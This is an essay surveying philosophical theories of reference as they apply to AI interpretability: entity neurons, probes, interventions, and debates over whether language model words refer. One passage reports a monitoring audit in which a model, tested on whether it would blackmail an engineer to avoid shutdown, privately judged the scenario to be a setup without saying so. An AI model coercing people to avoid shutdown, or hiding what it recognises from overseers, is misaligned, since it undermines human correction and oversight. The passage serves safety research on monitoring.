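# When an AI system's internal representation refers to a particular object

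## What it would mean for an internal state to be about one particular thing

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a video, into an output through many intermediate calculations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies those calculations, often describe parts of the network by naming things outside it, for example "a neuron for a person" or "a memory slot for a ball". Philosophers would call these claims about reference, the relation between a word or thought and the particular object it is about. They have argued over reference in language for more than a century, but whether anything similar holds inside a network, and how to check, are much newer questions.

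In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond consistently to one named individual. For Barack Obama, they found neuron 10941 in layer 2, and most misspellings and rephrasings of his name led them to the same neuron. Suppressing it damages the model's recall of facts about Obama but leaves recall about Donald Trump almost intact. A natural conclusion is that the neuron represents Obama.

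That conclusion runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the neuron represents something. Correlation alone is a poor reason to believe it. A person's heart rate rises with excitement, but few people would infer that the heart represents excitement. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a skeptic's sharper version of this objection, which is that any system that learns to predict text about the world will end up with internal quantities that correlate with things in the world, because efficient compression requires them. Some philosophers and linguists go further and doubt that a system trained only on text can refer to anything. Rhee (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, treating features that respond to particular entities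 as indirect evidence that models have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human language, while denying that they refer as people do.

A stronger claim is that the neuron represents one individual. Philosophers call this singular content, meaning content about one particular object rather than whatever fits a description or belongs to a kind. A neuron that fires at "Obama" might instead stand for American presidents in general, for whoever was the 44th president, or only for a certain string of letters. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a well-known case of the same problem, a unit in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A unit for bridges or for famous landmarks would also respond to it, so the unit's sensitivity to the bridge doesn't show which of these it represents. The researchers who found the unit therefore also checked its specificity, and found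 that its strongest activations occurred only when the input involved the bridge.

Requiring a state to be specific rules out states about kinds, but it does much less to rule out states about whatever fits a description. Exactly one person was the 44th president, so a neuron for whoever fits that description would fire at the same texts as a neuron for Obama. Some entries in the neuron map that Yona and colleagues published also don't look specific. The map assigns one neuron to both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another to both Troy and Helen of Troy. The search records activity at the last token of each name, and the names in each pair end in the same word, so "responds to the word Troy" describes the second neuron at least as well as anything that mentions a city or a woman. There are also neurons for "Paul" and "David", which the researchers located with prompts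 like "The origin of Paul" that don't specify which Paul is meant.

The most demanding claim is that the neuron keeps the same referent (the object it is about) when the surrounding text or the supposed facts change. Suppose a prompt begins, "Imagine that Obama had lost the 2008 election." If the neuron stands for whoever won that election, then within the imagined story it is about John McCain, but if it stands for Obama, it is still about Obama, who in the story is a defeated senator. Philosophers use such cases to distinguish names from descriptions, and they call a name that keeps its referent in these cases a rigid designator.

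### Inside a transformer

Qwen2.5-7B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through 28 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at each token position and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

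A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and it is how the vector at "his" can pick up something from "Obama" ten words earlier. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately, and this is where the neurons are. Yona and colleagues define a neuron as a pair of vectors: one detects a pattern in the residual stream and the other determines what the neuron adds to it. In simplified form, if $x$ is the residual stream at some position, the neuron has an activation

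$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the neuron adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to $x$. "The neuron fires" means that $a$ is large. Later layers have no separate access to $a$. They receive only the sum, to which thousands of other neurons have contributed.

Most neurons do not respond to just one recognizable thing. Many researchers now think that networks mostly use directions in activation space, each spread over many neurons. The strength of a direction $d$ at a given moment is the dot product $d \cdot x$, where $x$ is the activation vector. A space of $n$ dimensions can fit only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can use more directions than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called superposition. A direction or unit that responds to one recognizable thing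 or property is called a feature. Yona and colleagues call a single neuron that responds consistently to one named individual an entity cell.

### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses, however. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes the thing in the input that the component responds to. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" may therefore mean a direction in Claude or the bridge itself. Philosophers of mind call the internal item that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Neuron 10941 is a vehicle, with a place in the network and weights that anyone can download, but a list of those weights doesn't show its content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a given state represent cats rather than dogs or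 cat-shaped things. The same question arises for a state that represents one particular cat rather than another.

Much of what experiments establish about individuals concerns the vehicle. For example, most spellings of Obama's name lead back to neuron 10941, which shows that one vehicle serves many inputs and counts against a separate detector for each spelling. This doesn't establish that the vehicle has the same referent throughout. The word "here" keeps its spelling and meaning from one speaker to the next but refers to a new place each time. Likewise, a slot in a video model might carry the state of one ball for twenty frames and then, after two balls cross, carry the state of the other. Someone who looked only at the slot would miss the switch, because its vector would change smoothly.

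Different internal states can also refer to the same object, so counting the states doesn't tell us how many objects they refer to. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are two names for one man, and a network could easily have two neurons for him, or a neuron in an early layer and a different direction in a late one.

### What probes and interventions can show

Researchers have three main ways of connecting a vehicle with something outside the network.

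The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. A researcher collects residual-stream vectors $x$ from texts that mention Obama and texts that do not, and fits weights $w$ and a threshold $b$ so that $w \cdot x > b$ for the Obama texts only. If this works on new texts, the activations carry information about whether Obama has come up, and a very simple calculation can extract it. In *Use and usability*, a review of how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) stress that this shows little about the network itself, because information can be easy to decode even when nothing downstream uses it.

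Ablation tests whether the network uses a component by removing it and checking what the network can no longer do. Removal usually means setting the component's activation to zero or, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, to its average over many inputs. If the network then fails to recall facts about Obama but still recalls facts about other people, the component matters for Obama in particular. However, these replacement values can push the network into states it never enters in normal operation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell a neuron's importance from an artifact of the damage.

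An interchange intervention is more informative because the researcher can predict a specific change in the answer, not just a failure. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The spouse of Barack Obama is" and "The spouse of Donald Trump is", and copies an activation from the Trump run into the same place in the Obama run. If the answer switches from Michelle to Melania, and the same swap also switches answers about birthplace and party, the copied activation seems to determine whose facts the model retrieves. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable plays a hypothesized causal role.

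The researcher supplies both the hypothesis and the label on the variable, though. "Which person the question is about", "which president the question is about" and "which bundle of biographical facts is in play" all predict the switch to Melania. To separate them, the researcher needs prompts on which their predictions differ, and ordinary questions about famous people rarely provide any. Baker and colleagues give a biological example of how long this kind of ambiguity can last. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's strike at prey. They have therefore identified a vehicle and its use, but they still disagree about what it represents.

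### When people act on a reading

The gap between use and content matters in practice because AI companies now rely on readings of internal states. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward present-day safety work, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team wants to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly, and its investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

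One tool for this translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a residual-stream vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. The pair scores well when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In a simulated test where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, the translations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", even in runs where the model had written nothing similar.

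Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translations sometimes invent details that were not in the text, and that the company's researchers therefore read them for themes and look for independent confirmation. Checking a translation against the text will not always show whether it correctly identifies what the internal state refers to. Suppose a translation from the blackmail test mentions "the engineer". The underlying state might be about that engineer, or about whoever is going to shut the model down. An auditor who expects the danger to pass once the engineer changes jobs is assuming the state is about that engineer. The training score does not favor this reading, because two descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the vector equally well earn the same score, even if they refer to different individuals.

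### Two red balls

The problem is easy to overlook with Obama, since no other person fits the texts about him, but it is clearer with duplicates. Suppose two red balls look exactly alike, and a camera is pointed at one of them. A network processes the image and arrives at a state $r$ that captures everything visible, including the ball's color, size, texture and lighting. If the other ball were put in exactly the same spot, the image would be the same, so $r$ would be the same. If each ball was equally likely to be in front of the camera, it would take one bit of information to identify which one was there, but $r$ contains zero bits about that, and more neurons or a sharper lens would not add any.

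Encoding a ball's location doesn't settle whether a state is about that particular ball. With both balls in view, a state can encode "the red ball on the left", which only one ball fits. Suppose someone then switches the balls while the camera is off. The new image matches the old one, so the network is in the same state as before. If the content of that state is "whatever red ball is on the left", it is still correct, but a different ball now satisfies it. If the state is about the ball that was originally on the left, it now gets that ball's location wrong. The numbers are identical on both readings, which differ only in whether the network has made a mistake.

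For many networks, there may be no fact about which particular object an internal state refers to. A robot that has to pick up any red ball never needs to distinguish between two identical ones, and its state probably represents only "a red ball on the left". But if one of the balls belongs to a child who wants that one back, the robot can fail by fetching a perfect duplicate, so it makes sense to ask which ball its state is about.

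A state may be about one of the balls even if it contains no information that distinguishes that ball from the other. Similarly, a photograph is of the first ball if that ball was in front of the camera when the shutter opened, even if the second would have produced exactly the same print. Inspecting the print can't tell us which ball was there, because that is a fact about the print's history.

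## Reference inherited through a chain of use

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a particular object because of the name's history. He rejected descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it.

Descriptivism is the intuitive view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Most people have never met Barack Obama, but they know many things that are true only of him, and on this view that knowledge connects their word to him. John Searle defended a flexible version in which a name refers to whoever fits most of a bundle of descriptions, so it can still refer to someone when a few of the descriptions are wrong.

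Kripke's alternative begins with what he called a baptism, in which someone gives a name to an object. Usually the object is present, as when parents name a baby, but a description can also identify it. The parents then use the name with their friends, who use it with other people. Each new speaker intends to use the name for the same thing as the person she heard it from, and that is enough for her to refer to the original object. In Kripke's example, someone has heard of Richard Feynman but knows only that he is a famous physicist, and would have trouble telling him apart from Murray Gell-Mann. The speaker can still refer to Feynman because a chain of speakers connects them, even if the speaker doesn't remember where he heard the name.

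The intention matters because people can reuse a name without keeping its referent. If Kripke heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would start a new chain.

### Names whose users are mistaken

Kripke's best-known argument against descriptivism concerns Kurt Gödel. Most people who have heard of Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. Schmidt is then the person who fits the description, so descriptivism implies that most people have been referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke found this absurd. In his view, they have been referring to Gödel and saying something false about him.

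Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), imagines a woman, Martha, who has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Everything she has heard about him is false. Yet she can ask who Obama is or whether he is still alive, and her questions are about Obama. The case is far-fetched, but similar ones are common.

Descriptivists can reply, for example, that Martha associates the name with the description "the person whom the speaker I heard it from was talking about". This description picks out Obama, but only because it mentions the chain. It also requires Martha to think about where she got the name, which is demanding for a small child and perhaps more so for a neural network.

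### How a chain can change its referent

Gareth Evans accepted much of this but thought that Kripke had chosen the wrong causal connection. In "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), he pointed out that "Madagascar" was originally a name, in a slightly different form, for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied the name to the island. Today the name obviously refers to the island, but Kripke's rule implies that it still refers to part of the mainland, because Polo meant to use it as the sailors did.

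Evans therefore proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Nearly everything that people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, through explorers, maps and residents, so the name refers to the island.

Evans's account differs from descriptivism because the source of information can be different from the thing the information fits. In Kripke's story, "proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" fits Schmidt, but people believe it of Gödel because he stole Schmidt's proof and published it as his own. That makes Gödel the source, so Evans's account agrees with Kripke that "Gödel" refers to Gödel.

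Evans used the word "dominant" because information under one name can have several sources. He imagined that an impostor had replaced Napoleon in 1814. A historian's beliefs about Waterloo would then come from the impostor, but most of the life story he associates with "Napoleon" would still come from the original man. According to Evans, the historian's claims about Waterloo are false claims about Napoleon. Evans gave no formula for dominance, and he didn't think counting facts would be enough.

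### Whether a language model joins the chain

Many people doubt that language models can refer to things, because the models learn from text alone. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a model to a clever octopus that eavesdrops on people's messages and learns to imitate how they use "coconut" without ever having encountered a coconut. They argued that a model has access only to the form of words (their spelling and arrangement), and that form doesn't determine what words refer to.

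Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, agree that form doesn't determine reference, but they deny that this settles whether language models' words refer. They compare ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in sand with Luke, a student who sends a friend the same sentence after reading it in an unreliable article. Luke had never heard of Peano before reading the article. The ants haven't referred to anyone, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though his one substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

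Luke knows nothing about Peano. His advantage over the ants is that his word has a history that leads back to Peano. The words in a model's training data have such histories too, whether or not the model can detect them. A model that learned from the same article as Luke might therefore refer to Peano for the same reason that he does.

Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's ability to refer depends on whether it belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense, and perhaps on whether it can have a minimal intention to use words as that community does. They leave both questions open but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer successfully without any theory of reference.

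Koch tries to show that models don't need this intention. He assumes that they have no mental states, and argues that Kripke's requirement is meant to rule out cases like the aardvark by ensuring continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. People secure this continuity by intending, when they learn a name, to use it as others do. After that they rarely think about it, and the name keeps its referent unless they decide to use it differently. Training provides the continuity for a language model by adjusting its weights until it predicts how people continue their texts, and so uses each name much as they do. A model without intentions also can't decide to name an aardvark Napoleon. Koch notes that this is true only of models as companies now build them, and that someone could train a system to deviate from human usage.

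The Madagascar case is a problem for this argument, since Marco Polo also had a mechanism for preserving reference, and it failed. A model could likewise mix up two people with similar names and from then on attribute to one what it learned about the other. Koch responds by also adapting Evans's account. Evans described the information behind a name as a set of beliefs, but a notebook or a computer can also store information. Koch suggests that a model has, in place of beliefs, data about which words tend to occur around the name. People wrote those words because of what they had read, heard or seen, so the data have causal sources, and the name refers to the dominant one.

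### Is history enough?

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag denies that a word's history alone can settle its reference. He relies on a theory of explanation on which "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?", and a good answer has to cite something that makes the difference. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and José and Maryan don't. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it.

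Ostertag applies this to "water". The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. English speakers on Earth developed the word "water" around H₂O, which explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. This history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water in that history contained oxygen, so the chain leads back to both.

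Deferring to chemists, who distinguish water from oxygen, may not determine what ordinary speakers refer to with "water". Ostertag argues that chemists use the word more or less strictly depending on the experiment, so speakers would have to defer to the right uses. It's hard to see how they could do that without the beliefs and abilities that the word's history was supposed to replace.

Names face the same difficulty. The history of "Peano" leads back to Peano, but also to his head, which was present whenever he was. Presumably the name refers to the whole man because his parents meant to name a person. A model that borrows the name doesn't have to settle this again, because people already have. So Ostertag's argument is a stronger objection to a theory of how names first get their referents than to the claim that a model can inherit those referents. He also grants that a model's words could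 in principle refer if models had referential intentions, or if reference didn't depend on deference to others. His remaining disagreement with Koch is about whether training can replace an intention.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of expressions but warn against generalizing it to the rest of language. They accept this much even though they write as internalists, who hold that meaning depends on what is in a speaker's mind rather than on links between words and things outside it. Names like "Peano" are the obvious candidates for the narrow class. Koch, by contrast, extends his argument to words for natural and social kinds, such as "gold" and "money". The dispute matters less for claims about particular people and things, which depend mainly on names.

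### Grammar and design as alternatives to the chain

Two other philosophers agree with Koch that models' words refer but reject his explanation.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green thinks the appeal to chains is unnecessary. He borrows the idea of a phatic act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speaker performs one by producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not he understands them. If Green said "Mbwa anabweka" knowing no Swahili except that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, he would still have produced a Swahili sentence about a dog barking. Dust that happened to settle in the same pattern would not be a sentence. Green concludes that language models, because they are very good at grammar, produce real words with their usual meanings and referents.

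He also doubts Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as people, because models learn from statistical patterns and a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that he was describing what engineers design models to do, not how models do it. A person can still use an object's name without being able to perceive the object or perform some kinds of speech act.

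Koch then argues that phatic acts themselves require intentions. Austin said that the speaker must utter the words *as* belonging to a certain language, and someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go". Koch adds a counterexample in which he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and a person somewhere happens to have it. His grammar is correct, but he hasn't referred to that person.

Green could reply that, unlike "Obama", an invented sound has no established meaning for a speaker to pick up. That would answer the counterexample, but only by relying on whatever connects the established name to its bearer. Grammar may help to show that a model has produced the word "Aristotle", but not whether the word refers to the ancient philosopher or to Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. Green accepts this, saying that context will often settle which one is meant and that sometimes there will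 be no fact of the matter.

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that models' words can refer but denies that training connects a model to any chain of earlier use. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The count depends on the text of the books but not on whether their authors were expressing thoughts. For Wheeler, a model's words get their meaning from its designers, who intended the model to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat's display can be true for the same reason, although the thermostat doesn't intend anything.

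The comparison with counting understates how much training preserves. Kant would have used "and" about as often whatever he wrote about. But if Obama had married someone else, people would have written different things about him, and models trained on their texts would name a different spouse. Wheeler also supports his account of training with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works. He acknowledges that the model isn't introspecting when it describes itself, so the descriptions add little to the public documentation, which Koch doesn't dispute.

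Relying on designers raises a further problem. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine two teams that build the same language model, one to make a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences as part of a larger application. It would be strange if only the first team's model produced words that refer.

Wheeler's account also has an awkward consequence for singular content. He suggests that ChatGPT takes a name to stand for whoever fits a detailed set of descriptions, roughly as Searle thought people do. If so, and Obama turned out to have stolen someone else's life story, the model's word "Obama" would refer to that other person. The Gödel case shows that people don't use names this way.

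### Missing intentions and shared names

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models' words don't refer to anything. On their view, what a word means on a given occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and models lack the necessary ones.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determines what she said, even when the listeners' interpretation is more reasonable. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalize that any string of letters could mean indefinitely many things, and that a speaker's attitudes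 are needed to connect it with the conventions of one language rather than another.

The intention doesn't have to be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal, rather than of the equipment, leads her to speak. Reference therefore depends partly on what happens inside the speaker, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing suitable happens inside a language model. Their main reason is that a model gives the letters "bat" the same vector whatever they mean.

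That is true only at the start of the calculation. Attention then brings in information from the surrounding words, so the residual stream at "bat" differs between texts about caves and texts about cricket. Mandelkern and Linzen cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model, which found that its vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. If one of these vectors then leads the model to write about the animal rather than the cricket bat, it plays much the same role as Sita's concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that this amounts to an intention, but they would need another reason.

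Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection about shared names is harder to answer. It targets Cappelen and Dever's proposal, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), that an AI system's terms refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training. Millions of people are named "Muhammad". If the training texts are about many of them, the name may have no dominant source. If one does dominate, it is probably someone famous, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali. In that case, if a model gave an ordinary customer named Muhammad his credit score, its output would be about the boxer.

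Having different vectors for different contexts helps with part of this problem. A model can have one state for Muhammad Ali and another for the prophet Muhammad, each with a different man as its dominant source. But the customer may not appear in the training texts at all. If the model refers to him, it must be because he or his bank has just used his name in the conversation. Koch allows for this when he says that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message, though only for the duration of the chat. A theory of reference for language models therefore has to include the prompt as well as training. Cappelen and Dever's principle, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote it, mentions only training.

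Some names will still be unclear, as with the "Paul" and "David" neurons that Yona and colleagues found. Even the training data probably doesn't favor one Paul strongly enough to make the "Paul" neuron about him. On Evans's account, such a neuron may have no single referent, and the most accurate label for it may be "the name Paul".

### New names for new things

The model got every name discussed so far from someone who already used it. Lederman and Mahowald ask what happens when a model makes up a name.

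Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending a view they call bibliotechnism, which compares language models to libraries and printing presses. These technologies spread what people have said without having beliefs or intentions. A printed copy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him derivatively, because its author referred to him. So does a photocopy, even if the page blew into a faulty machine. A language model's sentences are often new, but they argue that these can also be meaningful derivatively. The individual words inherit their referents from the training data, and the model combines them in ways that depend on the data being intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

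Invented names are harder to fit into this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them using that name. The model described a "Marion Starlight" who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction, the revolt that ended the Reign of Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think that "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used that name for him before, so the model can't have inherited the reference.

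In a second task, where even the objects are new, a model draws a picture out of text characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald didn't run this task systematically and assumed that models could do it. Current coding agents do something similar when they create a file, name it and later use that name to edit it.

Defenders of bibliotechnism could look for human intentions elsewhere. One possible source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favors the kinds they prefer. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also complete the tasks. Another possible source is the person who wrote the prompt, but a random text generator could produce the same prompt, and the answer would seem to refer just as well. Lederman and Mahowald consider readers'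 intentions more promising. However, people can also read a meaning into marks left in the sand by the wind, so an appeal to readers needs some other way to distinguish those marks from real sentences.

A simpler explanation is that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should treat invented names as evidence that language models have intentions, though they don't claim the evidence is conclusive.

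Parts of the description in this example fit people other than Robespierre. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were executed with him, and the best-known pamphlet on behalf of the Third Estate, the commoners of France, was by the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. The model could have produced the same text whether or not it had settled on Robespierre. If it had, any details that don't fit him are mistakes about him. If it hadn't settled on anyone and was just producing facts that sounded right together, "Marion Starlight" refers at most to whoever fits them best.

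To find out which happened, a researcher would have to look inside the model. Suppose an activation carries "Robespierre" before the first fact appears, and replacing it with one from a run about Saint-Just changes all the later facts. That would be evidence that the activation picked out a particular person. Here, an internal state might explain what a word refers to, instead of the other way around.

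### From words to internal states

Ordinarily, a model uses a name that it learned from people, and the fact that the name refers does not directly imply anything about the model's internal states. A photocopier prints words that refer to Shakespeare, but none of its parts is about him. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, argue only about the words a model produces, and their arguments could succeed even if no neuron or vector in the model referred to anything.

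Vectors also lack the established usage that words inherit. English speakers settled long ago that "Obama" is the name of a man, but no community has ever used neuron 10941. Ostertag's problem therefore returns, because the neuron's history leads back to Obama, but also to his presidency and to the string of letters "Obama", and history alone doesn't determine which of these the neuron is about.

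Cappelen and Dever offer the most developed account of how reference passes from words to internal states. Their account uses mental files, which are stores of information that a thinker treats as being about one object. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this with a version of the Luke story. When a student named Lucy reads that Peano proved incompleteness, she opens a file labeled "Peano". If she later learns that he was an Italian mathematician, she adds this to the same file. The file is about Peano because he is the dominant causal source of the information in it, and it remains about him even if much of that information is false. Cappelen and Dever argue that this account doesn't require the thinker to be human. Any system that collects information under a label could have a file, and the file could refer even if the system had no beliefs or intentions.

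A file is internal, so it can connect a name with a vehicle. For Obama, the label might be neuron 10941, and the contents might be the facts the model retrieves when the neuron fires. The ablation result fits this well, since the model lost facts about Obama but few about Trump, as we would expect if the neuron gave access to one file among many.

The result doesn't show what the file is about, because that depends on where its contents came from. A researcher would have to work out which training texts shaped the neuron and then who or what caused people to write them. This is probably easy here, because although some of the training texts must mention the small Japanese city of Obama, far more exist because of the former president. For less famous names, it could be difficult even with full access to the training data, which companies often don't publish. Small models trained on texts the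 researcher has written or selected would suit this work better.

Kripke's Gödel and Schmidt case could arise for such a model. Suppose that every training text about one real person credits him with things that another person did. On Evans's account, the file that the model builds from these texts is about the first person and is mistaken, whereas descriptivism implies that it is about the second person and is correct. Both accounts predict the same activations and answers, so no probe or ablation could show which is right. Similarly, two networks with identical weights could have files about different people if their training texts were about different people.

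Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the proposal because, they say, one has to show that a file exists before asking about its source. In their view, a language model stores only statistics about tokens and no information about people or places. But statistics about tokens can also carry information about people. "Michelle" tends to follow "The spouse of Barack Obama is" because of whom Obama married, so someone who knew how people use the names could learn about his marriage from that statistic.

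They also object that most effects don't represent their causes. A footprint has a dominant causal source, but it isn't a thought about the person who left it. The same could be true of a neuron, however clear its history. Cappelen and Dever need another condition to distinguish files from footprints. One candidate is that the system uses the information to deal with its source, as Lucy does when she looks up Peano's other work. Another, developed in teleosemantics, is that training selected the state because it carried that information.

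## Reference from information, function and structure

The history of a name can explain why a model's word "Obama" refers to a man. As Rhee points out, it doesn't explain what kind of internal organization lets that inherited reference guide the model's behavior. Philosophers of cognitive science usually begin with the internal state and ask what causes, uses and history it must have to represent something. They developed their theories mostly for brains, whose cells have no established meaning, just as neuron 10941 has none.

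### Three criteria and how to test them

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, works out how to test a language model for conditions that many of these philosophers accept. She divides the model at some layer. The part below the cut turns an input $s$, such as a sentence, into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the part above it turns $h(s)$ into an output. The model performs a task $D$, made up of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. $Z$ is a property of the inputs whose possible values are a fixed list of labels. Most of Harding's examples are grammatical, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, but $Z$ could also be the person a question is about, with labels like "Obama" and "Trump". She asks when the pattern of activations across the whole task, $h(D)$, represents $Z$.

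Her information criterion requires the activations to carry information about $Z$. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a quarter of the questions are about each of four people, $H(Z)$ is 2 bits, and activations that always reveal the person carry all 2. To test this, a researcher trains a probe on some inputs and tries it on others. The probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so a small error guarantees that the activations carry a lot of information. A large error proves less, since a different probe might succeed.

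The use criterion requires the model to use this information for the task. Harding tests it with an intervention $a$ that makes probes for $Z$ less certain:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

This has to hold for every successful probe $g_Z$ that could plausibly resemble the way the upper layers read the activations. The intervention also has to preserve all other information, so probes for any other property $Y$ should predict almost exactly what they did before. Harding calls this the control condition. If the output then gets worse in the way we would expect from losing information about $Z$, the model was using that information.

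The words "in the way" matter because an intervention can make the output worse without erasing the information in question. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention erases the information about singular and plural, the probabilities should move toward 50% each. If the model gives "was" 99% instead, the output may be worse, but the model still represents the subject as singular. Similarly, erasing the information about which person a question concerns should spread the model's probability over the spouses of different people, but the model should still answer with someone's spouse.

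Harding's remaining criterion is that an activation vector must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent $Z$. In her example, the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher moves the activation so that the probes' predictions get closer to the true label, $p_Z(s)$, which here is "noun":

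$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_Z(s)\,\|\,g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_Z(s)\,\|\,g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The control condition applies again. If BERT now assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

No experiment can check every probe or every other property, and Harding presents the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) later adopted her criteria as a standard for when activations count as representations.

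For claims about individuals, however, the control condition can be impossible to meet. Let $Z$ be whether a text is about Obama and $Y$ whether it is about the 44th president. In ordinary texts the two properties always have the same label, so any successful probe for $Z$ is also a successful probe for $Y$. An intervention that lowers the probes' confidence about $Z$ therefore also lowers their confidence about $Y$, which the control condition forbids. Harding acknowledges that correlated properties are difficult to control for separately, and a perfect correlation like this one makes it impossible.

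### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a similar account without the misrepresentation criterion. On his view, an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behavior. Behavior is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances. Yetman counts objects as well as properties as features, and he doesn't tie representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, so Yetman thinks it would be odd to say that the map represents the city only for one trip.

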